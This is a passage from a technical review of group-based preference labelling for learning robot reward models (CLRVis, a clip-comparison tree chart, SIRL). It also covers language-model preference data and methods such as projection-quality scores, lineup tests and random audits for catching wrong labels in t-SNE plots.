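A reward model $\hat r$ gives a score to each state of the robot, meaning its posture and movement at one moment. People find it hard to supply such scores themselves. Zhang and colleagues tried asking for the average reward of each group and gave up on it. It is easier to say which of two states is better, and the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, connects such answers to scores. It gives the probability that a person prefers state $s_0$ to state $s_1$:

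$$P(s_0\succ s_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\hat r(s_0)-\hat r(s_1)\right)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising

$$L=-\sum\Bigl[y\log P(s_0\succ s_1)+(1-y)\log\bigl(1-P(s_0\succ s_1)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $s_0$ and 0 if they preferred $s_1$. With a probability of 0.73, an answer in favour of $s_0$ adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer in favour of $s_1$ adds 1.31.

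Each answer pushes the two scores apart or together with a strength of $|y-P|$. Suppose $s_0$ already leads by 4, so $P=0.982$. Another answer in its favour has a strength of only 0.018, while an answer against it has a strength of 0.982, so one wrong answer cancels about 55 right ones about the same pair. Errors can therefore do a lot of damage when a program turns one gesture into thousands of answers.

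### From four groups to 3,750 pairs

Zhang and colleagues call their system CLRVis. In each round, the user picks out groups of similar value among the 2,000 states on the plot and ranks them. The program then takes every two groups and pairs each state in the higher one with each state in the lower one. It trains the reward model as if the user had compared all these pairs separately. With $M$ groups of $S$ states each, the number of pairs is

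$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\,S^2.$$

Four groups of 25 states form 6 pairs of groups with 625 pairs of states in each, for a total of 3,750 comparisons. At three seconds each, a person would need more than three hours to make them one by one.

The 3,750 pairs contain far less information than 3,750 separate answers would, because they all follow from the order of the groups and which group each of the 100 states is in. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the time saved to match the number of pairs, since many are alike.

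Errors multiply in the same way. One state wrongly included in the user's loop enters 75 pairs, 25 with each of the other groups. The number of wrong pairs depends on how far the state is from its proper group. If a state from the best group is placed in the worst, 50 pairs put it below states it should rank above, and the other 25 put it below its equals. If a state from the second-best group is placed in the third, only the 25 pairs with the second-best group are wrong.

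These 75 pairs are 2 per cent of the total, a smaller share than people often get wrong when comparing clips one pair at a time, but they all push the score of one state in the same direction. Errors made one pair at a time tend to concern different states and partly cancel out. Mistyping the order of the groups does more damage. Swapping two neighbouring groups reverses 625 pairs, and swapping the best with the worst reverses 3,125.

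### How much time did CLRVis save?

Zhang and colleagues compared CLRVis with a version of DRLHP, a 2017 method that learns a reward from pairwise comparisons. They gave three simulated robots a new task each. An arm called Reacher had to touch a fixed dot, a cheetah had to stand on its head, and a swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe. The researchers wrote a true reward function for each task to measure how well the robot performed, but did not give it to the reward model.

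On the swimmer's task, the two methods did equally well and soon came close to the best possible result. On the other two tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran the pairwise method until it stopped improving, then checked how long CLRVis took to reach the same level.

| Task | Pairwise comparison | CLRVis | Speed-up | Time per comparison at which they would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 2.5 | 1.2 s |
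| Cheetah | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 6.9 | 0.4 s |

For the cheetah, that is half an hour of a person's time instead of three and a half hours. Because the pairwise method's labels contained no errors, the researchers had expected it to eventually match or overtake CLRVis. It came close but stayed slightly behind.

Nearly all of these results come from simulated annotators. For CLRVis, an algorithm grouped the dots on the t-SNE plot and dropped groups that were small or too varied. It then chose groups whose average true rewards were evenly spaced from lowest to highest, and ranked them correctly by those averages. A person does not know the true rewards, so they have to hover over dots to find the good and bad states, and may never find the best ones. The simulation did allow for some errors, since a group could contain states better or worse than its average.

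The comparison also favoured the pairwise method in some ways. Its simulated annotator never made a mistake and took three seconds per answer, the shortest time reported for the original method. However, that time was for comparing video clips, while CLRVis and the pairwise method both used still pictures here, which may be quicker to compare. The last column of the table shows how much the assumed time matters. If people needed only 1.2 seconds per pair, CLRVis would lose its advantage on Reacher, but it would keep its advantage on the cheetah at any realistic speed.

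A person measured the time for CLRVis over a few rounds, from when the plot appeared to when they submitted the ranking. Zhang and colleagues also ran the whole process with a person three times each on Reacher and the swimmer. The person did about as well as the simulated annotator on Reacher. On the swimmer, the person did better, but only because one simulated run had gone badly. The researchers did not test the cheetah this way because it would have taken too much of a person's time, so no full run with a human supports the paper's headline figure, a sevenfold speed-up.

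CLRVis also suits only some tasks. A single picture can show whether a cheetah is on its head, but not whether a robot has completed a backflip, because a backflip is a sequence of movements.

### Replacing the plot with a tree

Kompatscher and colleagues let people compare groups of one-second clips, which makes it possible to teach movements such as backflips. They considered a t-SNE plot like the one in CLRVis but decided against it because users have to find and lasso the groups themselves, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. *Hierarchical clustering* finds the groups automatically. It starts with every clip in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The result is a tree, from which the user can pick a small group of near-identical movements or a large, loose one.

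The researchers also tested which method produced better groups. They measured the distance between clips with dynamic time warping, which aligns movements that happen at different speeds before comparing them. In ten runs on a task with a known reward, they grouped the clips with the tree and with a clustering algorithm applied to PCA and t-SNE plots. Rewards varied significantly less within the tree's groups than within those from t-SNE ($p=0.0016$) or PCA ($p=0.0001$). This fits the known problem of false neighbours, which are points that appear close together on such plots but are far apart in the original data.

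The test does not show that CLRVis would do better with a tree. CLRVis plots learned representations that partly reflect reward, whereas the plots in this test used only the robot's joint angles and positions. The test also used an algorithm to draw the groups, and a person who can open the dots to inspect them might have drawn better ones. Neither team asked people to try both displays.

The finished tool draws the tree as a set of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and segments further out are progressively larger groups. Clicking two segments shows the two groups of videos side by side. The user can remove clips that do not fit, or move them to the other group, before picking the better group. Coloured lines across the middle of the chart mark comparisons already made, and grey lines mark those the program suggests.

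The suggestions come from three reward models trained side by side. A good suggestion is a pair of groups where the models disagree about which group is better but agree about the clips inside each one. The program scores each pair of groups by

$$s=\frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\,v_{\text{within}}+\epsilon},$$

where the two $v$ terms measure the disagreement between and within the groups, $r$ is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the disagreement is 0.6 between the groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of equal size score 3. Groups of eight and four score 1.5.

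### Why fewer pairs worked better

Kompatscher and colleagues first followed CLRVis in turning a comparison of groups with $m$ and $n$ members into all $m\times n$ pairs, but the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The researchers then sampled only $\max(m,n)$ pairs, with every clip in at least one, so two groups of 25 produced 25 pairs instead of 625.

They attribute the improvement to less overfitting, and one of their examples suggests how this could happen. Early in training, a walking robot mostly falls over. Standing is obviously better than lying on the ground, but a reward model that learns only this will teach the robot to stand still. The model also needs subtler comparisons, such as crawling forward being better than lying still. Suppose the user gives the obvious answer with two groups of eight clips and the subtle one with two single clips. The obvious answer then counts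 64 times as much as the subtle one if all pairs are used, and eight times as much with the smaller sample.

The smaller sample leaves the share of wrong pairs unchanged, but it changes how much one careless gesture can outweigh all the others. If the program matched the four groups of 25 in the earlier example one to one, there would be 150 pairs, and the misplaced state would be in three of them, which is still 2 per cent.

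Zhang and colleagues had also seen their robots get stuck, but they suspected the cause was that the states on the plot were too similar. To fix this, they switched the robot to random movements partway through each episode. Both explanations are plausible, and neither paper reports a controlled test of its remedy.

### What the simulations credit to exploration

To find out where the benefit comes from, Kompatscher and colleagues simulated three kinds of annotator on six tasks. The first compared single clips that the program chose, the second compared groups that the program chose, and the third compared groups that it chose itself, which was meant to represent a person exploring the chart. Each number below is the average final reward over five runs, followed by the standard deviation. Higher is better on every task, but the scales differ.

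| Task | Single clips | Groups, program chooses | Groups, annotator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| Cheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| Mountain car | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| Grid world | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

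The researchers put all tasks on a common scale and report that rewards were 69.34 per cent higher when the annotator chose the groups than with pairwise comparison ($p=0.009$). When the program chose the groups, rewards were 41.3 per cent higher than with pairwise comparison, but this difference was not significant ($p=0.11$). The annotator's groups led to rewards 28.0 per cent higher than the program's, which was also not significant ($p=0.26$). The simulation therefore supports comparing groups chosen by the annotator over comparing single clips, but it does not establish that exploring the chart adds anything to comparing groups.

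The percentages are also hard to interpret. The last two add up to the first, which percentages of different baselines would not normally do, so they are probably differences on the common scale. Because that scale's zero point is arbitrary, "69 per cent higher" does not mean the robot performs 69 per cent better.

Comparing groups produced an average of 1,209 training pairs when the program chose the groups and 690 when the annotator did, while comparing single clips produced 400. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with the same number of pairs for each method. On the common scale, the averages were 0.92 for the annotator's groups, 0.58 for single clips and about zero for the program's groups. The program's groups did significantly worse than single clips ($p=0.035$), so their earlier lead must have come from the extra pairs. The annotator's groups did significantly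 better than the program's ($p=0.0008$), but their lead over single clips was not quite significant ($p=0.08$).

This suggests that a well-chosen comparison is more useful than a typical one. It is weaker evidence about human annotators, because the simulated annotator chose its groups by their true rewards, spreading the comparisons evenly from worst to best. CLRVis's simulated annotator had the same advantage. A real person has to find that range by watching clips, and the simulation did not count that time.

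### Ten experts, 21 minutes each way

Kompatscher and colleagues also tested the tool with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. After half an hour of training, each person spent 21 minutes teaching a one-legged robot to hop to the right by comparing single clips, and another 21 minutes teaching it with the chart. The order varied between participants. The researchers asked them to follow the program's suggestions about two-thirds of the time when using the chart.

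| | Single clips | Groups from the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of preferences | 204 | 381 |
| Range | 138–248 | 226–584 |
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

The experts produced 86.7 per cent more preferences with the chart than with single clips, and nine of the ten produced more. But a preference here means a training pair, and one judgement about two groups of four clips counts as four, so part of the increase comes from how preferences are counted. The final reward is a better measure. It was 61 per cent higher with the chart, but with only ten people the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the ten trained a better robot with the chart. If the tools were equally good, at least seven would do so about one time in six.

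The lower error rate is more surprising, since one bad judgement about groups creates several wrong pairs. It may occur because people's misjudgements of single clips average out over a group. Suppose one clip is better than another by 1 unit, and a person's impression of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. They will pick the wrong clip 24 per cent of the time. With two groups of four such clips, and independent errors, they will pick the wrong group 8 per cent of the time. This works only if the groups are uniform. Kompatscher and colleagues note that outliers in a group could raise the error rate, and that nobody has established when this would happen.

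*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for RLHF* (2025), the journal version of the paper, reports that some experts gave more preferences with the chart but trained worse robots. Participants rated the chart more efficient and useful than single clips, but harder to use. The most successful participant with the chart found it more mentally demanding, and also had the second-best result with single clips, so some of that success was probably skill. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round, a tenth of the number of dots on a CLRVis plot.

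The experts in the study took about 6.2 seconds per pairwise comparison, roughly twice the three seconds that Zhang and colleagues assumed in the CLRVis experiments. The two figures are not directly comparable, because clips take longer to judge than still pictures, but the assumption does not seem to put the pairwise method at a disadvantage.

### Teaching the representation before the reward

A model that learns to group states by reward may fail when the task changes, because two states can deserve the same reward for different reasons. For a robot carrying coffee, height above the table and distance from a laptop might matter equally in one task, but only distance from the laptop might matter in the next. CLRVis encourages such grouping because its plot partly reflects the rewards learned so far.

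Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, separate the two steps. They show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most similar. The answers train the encoder, and only afterwards does the person compare movements to teach a particular reward. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the representations of the two similar movements, $N$ is that of the odd one out, and $d$ is the squared distance, the loss for one answer is

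$$\max\bigl(d(P_1,P_2)-d(P_1,N)+\alpha,\,0\bigr)+\max\bigl(d(P_1,P_2)-d(P_2,N)+\alpha,\,0\bigr).$$

This is a triplet loss with $P_1$ as the anchor in the first term and $P_2$ as the anchor in the second. In one dimension, with $P_1$ at 0, $P_2$ at 1, $N$ at 1.5 and a margin $\alpha$ of 1, the first term is zero because $N$ is far enough from $P_1$. The second term is 1.75 because $N$ is too close to $P_2$, so training pushes those two points apart.

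In simulation, a representation trained on 1,000 such answers was better at predicting the features that mattered than the alternatives, which included an encoder trained to rebuild its input and encoders trained on the same number of preference answers. It also led to more accurate reward models on two simulated robots. With only 100 answers, the method was no better than a random encoder on the more complex robot. Encoders trained on preferences often did worse than random ones, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to features that happened to correlate with the preferences in the training data.

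The researchers then trained one shared encoder on similarity answers from ten people, who gave 100 each. Its error in predicting the two relevant features was half that of a random encoder. Reward models built on it were also significantly more accurate, even for a person whose answers were left out of the encoder's training. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some people judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had also told them which two features mattered, which a robot's owner would normally have to work out alone.

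The method needs 1,000 answers up front, so it saves time only if the same encoder serves many people or tasks. The study did not measure total human time. The method also doesn't use a plot. A person lassoing similar movements on one could supply many of these triplets at once, as long as they grouped by resemblance rather than by reward, but neither Bobu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this.

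### Language-model preference data

Very little work applies group labelling to the preference data that companies use to train language models. Pairwise comparison dominates there too, although *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls it a very limited way to give feedback. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six feedback interfaces, three for robots and three for language models. The robot interfaces include CLRVis and the chart by Kompatscher and colleagues, but none of the language model interfaces displays a plot or accepts labels for groups. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), how such interfaces affect their users is "not well-studied".

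The nearest equivalent is ranking. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs were highly correlated, like those from a CLRVis ranking, and the reward model overfitted when trained on them as separate examples. Shi says the solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step.

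Text is also harder to label in groups than robot postures, because a person can take in a posture at a glance but has to read an answer. Reading 100 answers of 200 words each would take about 80 minutes. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of human ratings of translations, found that showing two translations side by side reduced the time per translation, but adding a third or fourth did not reduce it further. The annotators said they could handle between two and four at once.

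Groups of answers are also hard to compare when the answers respond to different prompts. All the postures on a CLRVis plot belong to one task, so any two are comparable. A plot of answers to thousands of prompts would put a good recipe near other recipes and a good proof near other proofs, and ranking the recipes above the proofs would be meaningless. Groups would have to consist of answers to the same prompt, or differ in a quality that applies to every prompt, such as politeness.

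Newer interfaces have been designed to improve each comparison rather than speed it up. *DxHF*, by Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), breaks two answers into separate claims and links corresponding claims. In a study with 160 participants, the interface raised accuracy by 5 per cent on average but added 18 seconds per comparison.

People use existing plots of preference data to inspect the data. A viewer by Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows two UMAP plots, one of the examples in a preference dataset and one of the features that a language model computes for them. Clicking a group shows whether a feature is stronger in the answers people chose or in those they rejected, which may predict what the model will learn from the data. The viewer recomputes each difference on two halves of the dataset and flags those whose direction differs between the halves. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient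 Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, maps preference data by the quality of the answers and how much they vary, to select the most useful examples. Neither tool collects new labels for groups of examples.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a program that lets people correct a preference model in words rather than by labelling a plot. A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over another and condenses them into a few named qualities, such as a film's emotional depth. The program then finds a direction in the latent space for each quality. After every choice, it shows what it has inferred, such as that the person loves emotional films, and the person can remove or change the inference.

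About 450 people tried this with moral dilemmas and another 450 with films, making 20 choices each. Restricting the preference model to the named directions made it 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than restricting it to random ones. Removing wrong inferences added another 4.5 points for the dilemmas but nothing for the films. Changing the strength of inferences added about 2.5 points for both. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the model had little else to learn from.

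In every group that could correct the model, people preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one. This included the people who removed inferences about films, although their corrections had not made the model's predictions more accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to language models' answers, but only to identify qualities that distinguished them. The 15 qualities captured just 6 per cent of the variation between answers, compared with 15 to 17 per cent in the other domains. Nobody has yet tested whether correcting them would improve a language model's reward.

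## What becomes of a wrong label, and which checks catch it?

A user who gives a false group one label may never discover the mistake, because retraining can make the group real. Suppose t-SNE draws 20 wolves among 40 huskies, although the encoder represents the two animals differently. The user opens a few dots, sees huskies, lassos all 60 and labels them "husky". Retraining the encoder on these labels pulls the wolves' representations towards those of the huskies. On the next plot, the 60 dots form a tighter group, and the user takes this as confirmation that the label was right.

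Wrong labels pull harder than right ones at first. Let $w_h$ and $w_w$ be the classifier's weights for huskies and wolves, and $p$ the probability it gives to "husky". For an image labelled "husky", training pushes the representation $z$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=(1-p)\,(w_h-w_w).$$

A real husky with $p=0.9$ gets a push of strength 0.1, while a mislabelled wolf with $p=0.1$ gets a push of 0.9, nine times as strong. The push fades as $p$ approaches 1, so by the end of training the mislabelled wolf no longer stands out. Correct labels on other wolves push the other way, but a large network can usually fit both the correct and the wrong labels by memorising the exceptions.

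The same thing can happen in any system that redraws the plot from a representation trained on the user's labels. Training moves inputs with the same label together, so a neat plot shows that the model has fitted the labels, whether or not they are right. CLRVis is vulnerable because it adds the reward model's representation to the one it plots, but a system that freezes the encoder and ignores labels when it draws the plot avoids this problem. *Distortion-aware Brushing for Reliable Cluster Analysis in Multidimensional Projections* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism of earlier labelling tools, in which mistakes caused by a distorted first plot can spread through later rounds of training.

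Cashman and colleagues found that scientists often check a plot against known labels and then explore the same plot for new patterns. This is reasonable if the labels were not used to make the plot, but circular if the encoder was trained on them.

### How neat can a plot of wrong labels become?

If training continues after a classifier gets every training example right, the representations of examples with the same label typically converge towards their average. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) named this *neural collapse*. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove for one kind of three-layer network that whenever the training loss and its gradient are both small, representations within each class barely vary.

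The class averages also spread out evenly. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows, in a simplified model with equally common classes, that a training setting can change the angle between the averages. For ten classes, the angle ranges from about 96 degrees to 90. At both extremes, every class is equally far from every other, so huskies are as far from wolves as from lorries.

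Representations can collapse in this way even when the labels are wrong. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained networks of various sizes. The large networks memorised all the labels, and their representations collapsed as they do with correct labels. The researchers measured the collapse but did not plot it. A plot of these training images would show ten tight groups, each a random mixture of aeroplanes, frogs, ships and the other classes. Such a network could do no better than guess on new images.

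A cleaner plot is better evidence when it shows inputs that the model did not train on. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a t-SNE plot shows test images of cats and cars. The share of dots whose nearest neighbour was of the same class rose from 62 per cent with an untrained network to 78 per cent after training on correct labels. Training on random labels could have produced this improvement only by luck. It is less clear how tightly new inputs gather around the class averages. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites one paper that found neural collapse only in training data and another that found it in new data too.

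The damage may also depend on the layer. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that early layers learn useful structure from images with random labels, while later layers specialise in the labels. In some settings, networks first trained on random labels learned new images faster, although their final accuracy with real labels was lower in the examples shown. Most tools plot one of the last layers, where wrong labels have the strongest effect. For comparison, the user can plot an earlier layer or keep a copy of the encoder from before any labelling.

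### Looking inside a neat group

When a label wrongly merges two classes, the model's learned representation can still distinguish them. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unrelated pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels. A plot of all the training images showed five neat groups. But separate t-SNE plots of each group showed it split into its two original classes, even after 1,000 epochs of training.

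To check that these subgroups were real, they had an algorithm divide each group in two and trained a classifier on the ten resulting labels. The classifier was more than 93 per cent accurate on new images, about as good as a network trained on the ten true labels. However, they gave the algorithm the number of subgroups in each group, which a user would not know.

Drawing each class separately after training is therefore an easy way to look for merged classes. t-SNE can also split a uniform group, so the user has to look at images from each piece. The method is weakest for the mistakes people are most likely to make. When Yang and colleagues used broad but sensible classes, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Huskies and wolves would probably stay mixed too. One type of network, VGG, showed no subgroups even for the unrelated pairs.

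Early in training, the images formed ten groups, as their appearance suggests, and only later merged into the five groups set by the labels. A plot made early in training could therefore show that the labels combine distinct groups, which can't be seen in the final plot.

Some of the remaining checks compare the plot with the representation, so they can catch a false group before the encoder trains on it but not afterwards. Audits and second annotators check the person's labels, and held-out data tests the model.

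### Trustworthiness and continuity

*Trustworthiness* measures how free a plot is of false neighbours, and *continuity* how free it is of missing ones. Both rank every input's neighbours by distance, once in the latent space and once on the plot. Let $U_i$ be the inputs that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the plot but not in the latent space, and let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $j$ among $i$'s neighbours in the latent space. With $n$ inputs,

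$$T=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_i}(r_{ij}-k).$$

Continuity swaps the two spaces. $V_i$ contains the inputs that are among the $k$ nearest in the latent space but not on the plot, and $s_{ij}$ is the rank on the plot:

$$C=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in V_i}(s_{ij}-k).$$

A score of 1 means no errors. The fraction in front scales the penalties so that the worst possible score is 0, provided $k$ is less than half of $n$.

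Suppose five inputs lie on a line in the latent space, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 2.5, D at 10 and E at 11.2. The plot places A to D correctly but puts E at 0.4, between A and B. With $k=1$, the penalties are as follows.

| Input | Nearest on the plot | Its rank in the latent space | Penalty | Nearest in the latent space | Its rank on the plot | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | 4 | 3 | B | 2 | 1 |
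| B | E | 4 | 3 | A | 2 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 |
| D | C | 2 | 1 | E | 3 | 2 |
| E | A | 4 | 3 | D | 4 | 3 |

The penalties add up to 10 for trustworthiness and 7 for continuity. Multiplying each by 1/15 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $T=0.33$ and $C=0.53$, which is a clear warning. If the user then gives A, B and E the same label, and retraining moves E to 0.4 in the latent space too, the model becomes worse. But the plot and the latent space now agree perfectly, so both scores rise to 1.

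An average over all inputs can also hide a serious local error. If 40 dots out of 2,000 each have ten plot neighbours that are as far away as possible in the latent space, those 40 dots lower trustworthiness by only 0.02. Calculating the penalty for each dot and colouring the plot by it is more useful. *Measuring and Explaining the Inter-Cluster Reliability of Multidimensional Projections* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2021) proposes two related scores that measure how well the projection preserves whole groups, and these can also be mapped dot by dot.

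Some projection methods rule out one kind of error. *ISilDR* describes a method that orders all the points along a line and spaces each consecutive pair by its real distance. The distance between any other two points is the sum of the steps between them, which is never shorter than their direct distance. The plot can therefore separate true neighbours, but it never places dots too close together. PCA can shrink distances but never stretch them, so the user can trust close dots on the first plot and gaps on a PCA plot.

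### Precision and recall

van der Hoorn and colleagues consider scores like trustworthiness hard to interpret, partly because they depend on $k$ and it is unclear whether $k$ should match the perplexity. Their own method, which checks the neighbour links before the layout, uses two measures, precision and recall.

Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label:

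$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{same label}}w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

A husky with links of weight 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to other huskies and one of 0.4 to a wolf has a precision of $2.0/2.4=0.83$.

Recall measures whether a class hangs together. If a point has links to $t$ others with its label, lacks a direct link to $f$ of them, and cannot reach $g$ of them even through a chain of points with that label, then

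$$R_i=\frac{t}{t+\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g}.$$

Suppose there are nine other huskies, three directly linked to this one and four more reachable through those three. Then $t=3$, $f=6$ and $g=2$. Recall is 0.33 with $\alpha=1$, which requires a direct link to every member of the class, and 0.6 with $\alpha=0$, which also allows indirect links.

In a data set of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, UMAP split one class in two and drew another class between the parts. Recall for the split class was very high, so the links connected its two parts and the layout had caused the split. A second run with the same settings drew the class in one piece.

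Another data set covered six kinds of human activity. One class had a precision of 97 per cent, but the other five shared many links and seemed to form two larger groups. The researchers used an algorithm to divide the original data into three groups, and precision rose considerably when they used those groups as the labels.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues advise against adjusting the links to fit the labels, because this could impose groups that the data do not have. Retraining the encoder on wrong labels has the same effect. If the retrained encoder gathers the 20 wolves among the huskies, they will mostly link to points labelled "husky", and precision will be high despite the wrong labels. The measures are therefore most useful on a representation from before the encoder was trained on the labels. The researchers demonstrated the measures on examples but did not test them with users.

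### Showing the original distances while the user selects

A tool can show the original distances while the user works with the plot. In *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2015) tested a display that recolours the whole plot whenever the user points at a dot, with paler colours for inputs closer to it in the original data. A false neighbour then shows up as a dark patch beside a pale one.

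Twenty-four data analysts answered questions about eight data sets with the plain plot and with the colours. When judging whether two sets of dots belonged to the same group, they were 35 per cent (probably percentage points) more accurate with the colours, and 74 per cent more accurate on the hard questions. They were also better at spotting outliers and dots with the wrong class, but took about twice as long. The colours did not help them count the groups on a whole plot, and counting took three times as long with them. Everyone used the plain plot first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

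People's confidence in their labels had little relation to whether the labels were right. A tool that asks users to recheck only the labels they are unsure about would therefore miss many mistakes.

Distortion-aware brushing, the tool that Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues built, moves the dots as the user selects them. The user holds a circular brush over part of the plot. The program starts from the point under the brush with the most close neighbours in the original data, together with the nearest of those neighbours that are also under the brush. It then calculates how close every other point $p$ is to this selection $C$:

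$$\text{closeness}(p,C)=\frac{\sum_{q\in N(p)\cap C}\text{sim}(p,q)}{\sum_{q\in N(p)}\text{sim}(p,q)}.$$

Here $N(p)$ is the set of $p$'s nearest neighbours in the original data, and the similarity of two points depends on how many near neighbours they share. If a point's five neighbours have similarities to it of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the two most similar are in the selection, its closeness is $(5+4)/15=0.6$. Points with a closeness of 1 move under the brush, and points with a closeness of 0 move away. The rest form a ring around the selection, and the user decides which of them to include. The calculation repeats as the selection grows.

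The researchers compared this tool with three older ones in two studies of 12 people each. Participants had to select all the images of one digit on a plot of 200 to 800 dots. On plots with little distortion, all four tools worked well. When the plot had many false or missing neighbours, accuracy dropped with the older tools but not with the new one. The new tool was the most accurate overall in both studies, but also the slowest. Twenty of the 24 participants felt most confident using it.

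The task suited the tool because the researchers had picked digits that were well separated in the original data, where neighbours nearly always had the same label. In the husky example, the tool would push the wolves out of the selection before retraining but pull them in afterwards. Jeon and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since the tool keeps bringing users more of what they have already selected. Users can counter this by returning all the dots to their original positions.

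### Grouping before drawing

Another way to avoid selecting false neighbours is to have an algorithm group the representations in the latent space before plotting them. The plot shows each group in its own colour, and the user labels the groups instead of drawing loops. The user can see that the projection has split a group if its colour is scattered across the plot, and knows not to lasso two groups together if their colours overlap.

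The tree that Kompatscher and colleagues built for robot movements works on this principle, but they did not compare it with a plot in their user test.

This method cannot correct a poor representation. If the encoder places huskies and wolves together, the algorithm will group them together too. The result also depends on how many groups the user asks for. Users may also inspect a ready-made group less carefully than one they have drawn themselves.

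### The lineup test

A lineup tests whether a plot looks different from plots of data without groups. The tester draws 19 artificial data sets from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance matrix as the real representations, then plots these and the real data using the same projection method and settings. A viewer who has not seen the real plot looks at all 20 in random order and picks the one with the clearest groups. If the real data have no more structure than the cloud, the viewer has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

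More viewers make the test stricter. If three people each see a lineup with fresh artificial data, the chance that at least two of them pick the real plot by accident is

$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3\approx0.007.$$

Comparing the real plot with plots of artificial data catches groups that the projection method creates from noise, and it also guards against people's tendency to see patterns that aren't there. It can also expose the stable false patches that *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes, because the artificial data would produce similar patches and the real plot would not stand out.

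Passing the test does not show that any particular group is real. One true group is enough to make a plot recognisable, even if the others are false. A long curved band with no groups is also enough, because it looks nothing like a projected cloud.

A lineup also cannot detect wrong labels that the model has learned. The network that Zhu and colleagues trained on random labels has ten real groups in its latent space, so viewers would pick out its plot every time. To test the labels, one could train 19 more copies of the network, each with the user's labels shuffled among the inputs, and plot new inputs from all 20 networks. If the user's labels carry information, their plot should look more orderly than the others. But that takes 20 training runs, and measuring accuracy on new inputs would test much the same thing.

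### Auditing a batch of labels

The direct way to find wrong labels is to open some of the labelled inputs. Suppose a user has given 300 dots one label, then opens 30 of them at random and finds that all 30 are correct. If a share $p$ of the labels were wrong, the chance of this result would be about $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting it to 5 per cent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/30}=0.095.$$

If a check of 30 labels chosen at random from 300 finds no errors, then with 95 per cent confidence, up to 9.5 per cent of the labels could still be wrong. That is about 28 of the 300, or 27 by an exact calculation for a group of this size. If one of the 30 is wrong, the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

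To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three of the 300 labels are wrong, the user would have to check 189 of them at random and find no mistakes. Random samples can also easily miss small subgroups. If the group contains ten wolves, a sample of 30 will include none of them about a third of the time.

Even a small audit catches the worst accidents, though, such as the mislabelled batch that led Matt and colleagues to exclude a participant.

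The sample of dots that users open to check has to be random, because users left to choose tend to open dots in the middle of a group, while the odd inputs often lie at its edge. They can improve the sample by adding dots with high trustworthiness penalties, but should count these separately, because their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among the rest.

Unlike the checks on the plot, an audit works just as well after retraining. Even if the dot for a wolf labelled "husky" has moved, a user who opens the picture can still see the mistake. But the audit fails if the user cannot tell a wolf from a husky.

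### Adding a second annotator

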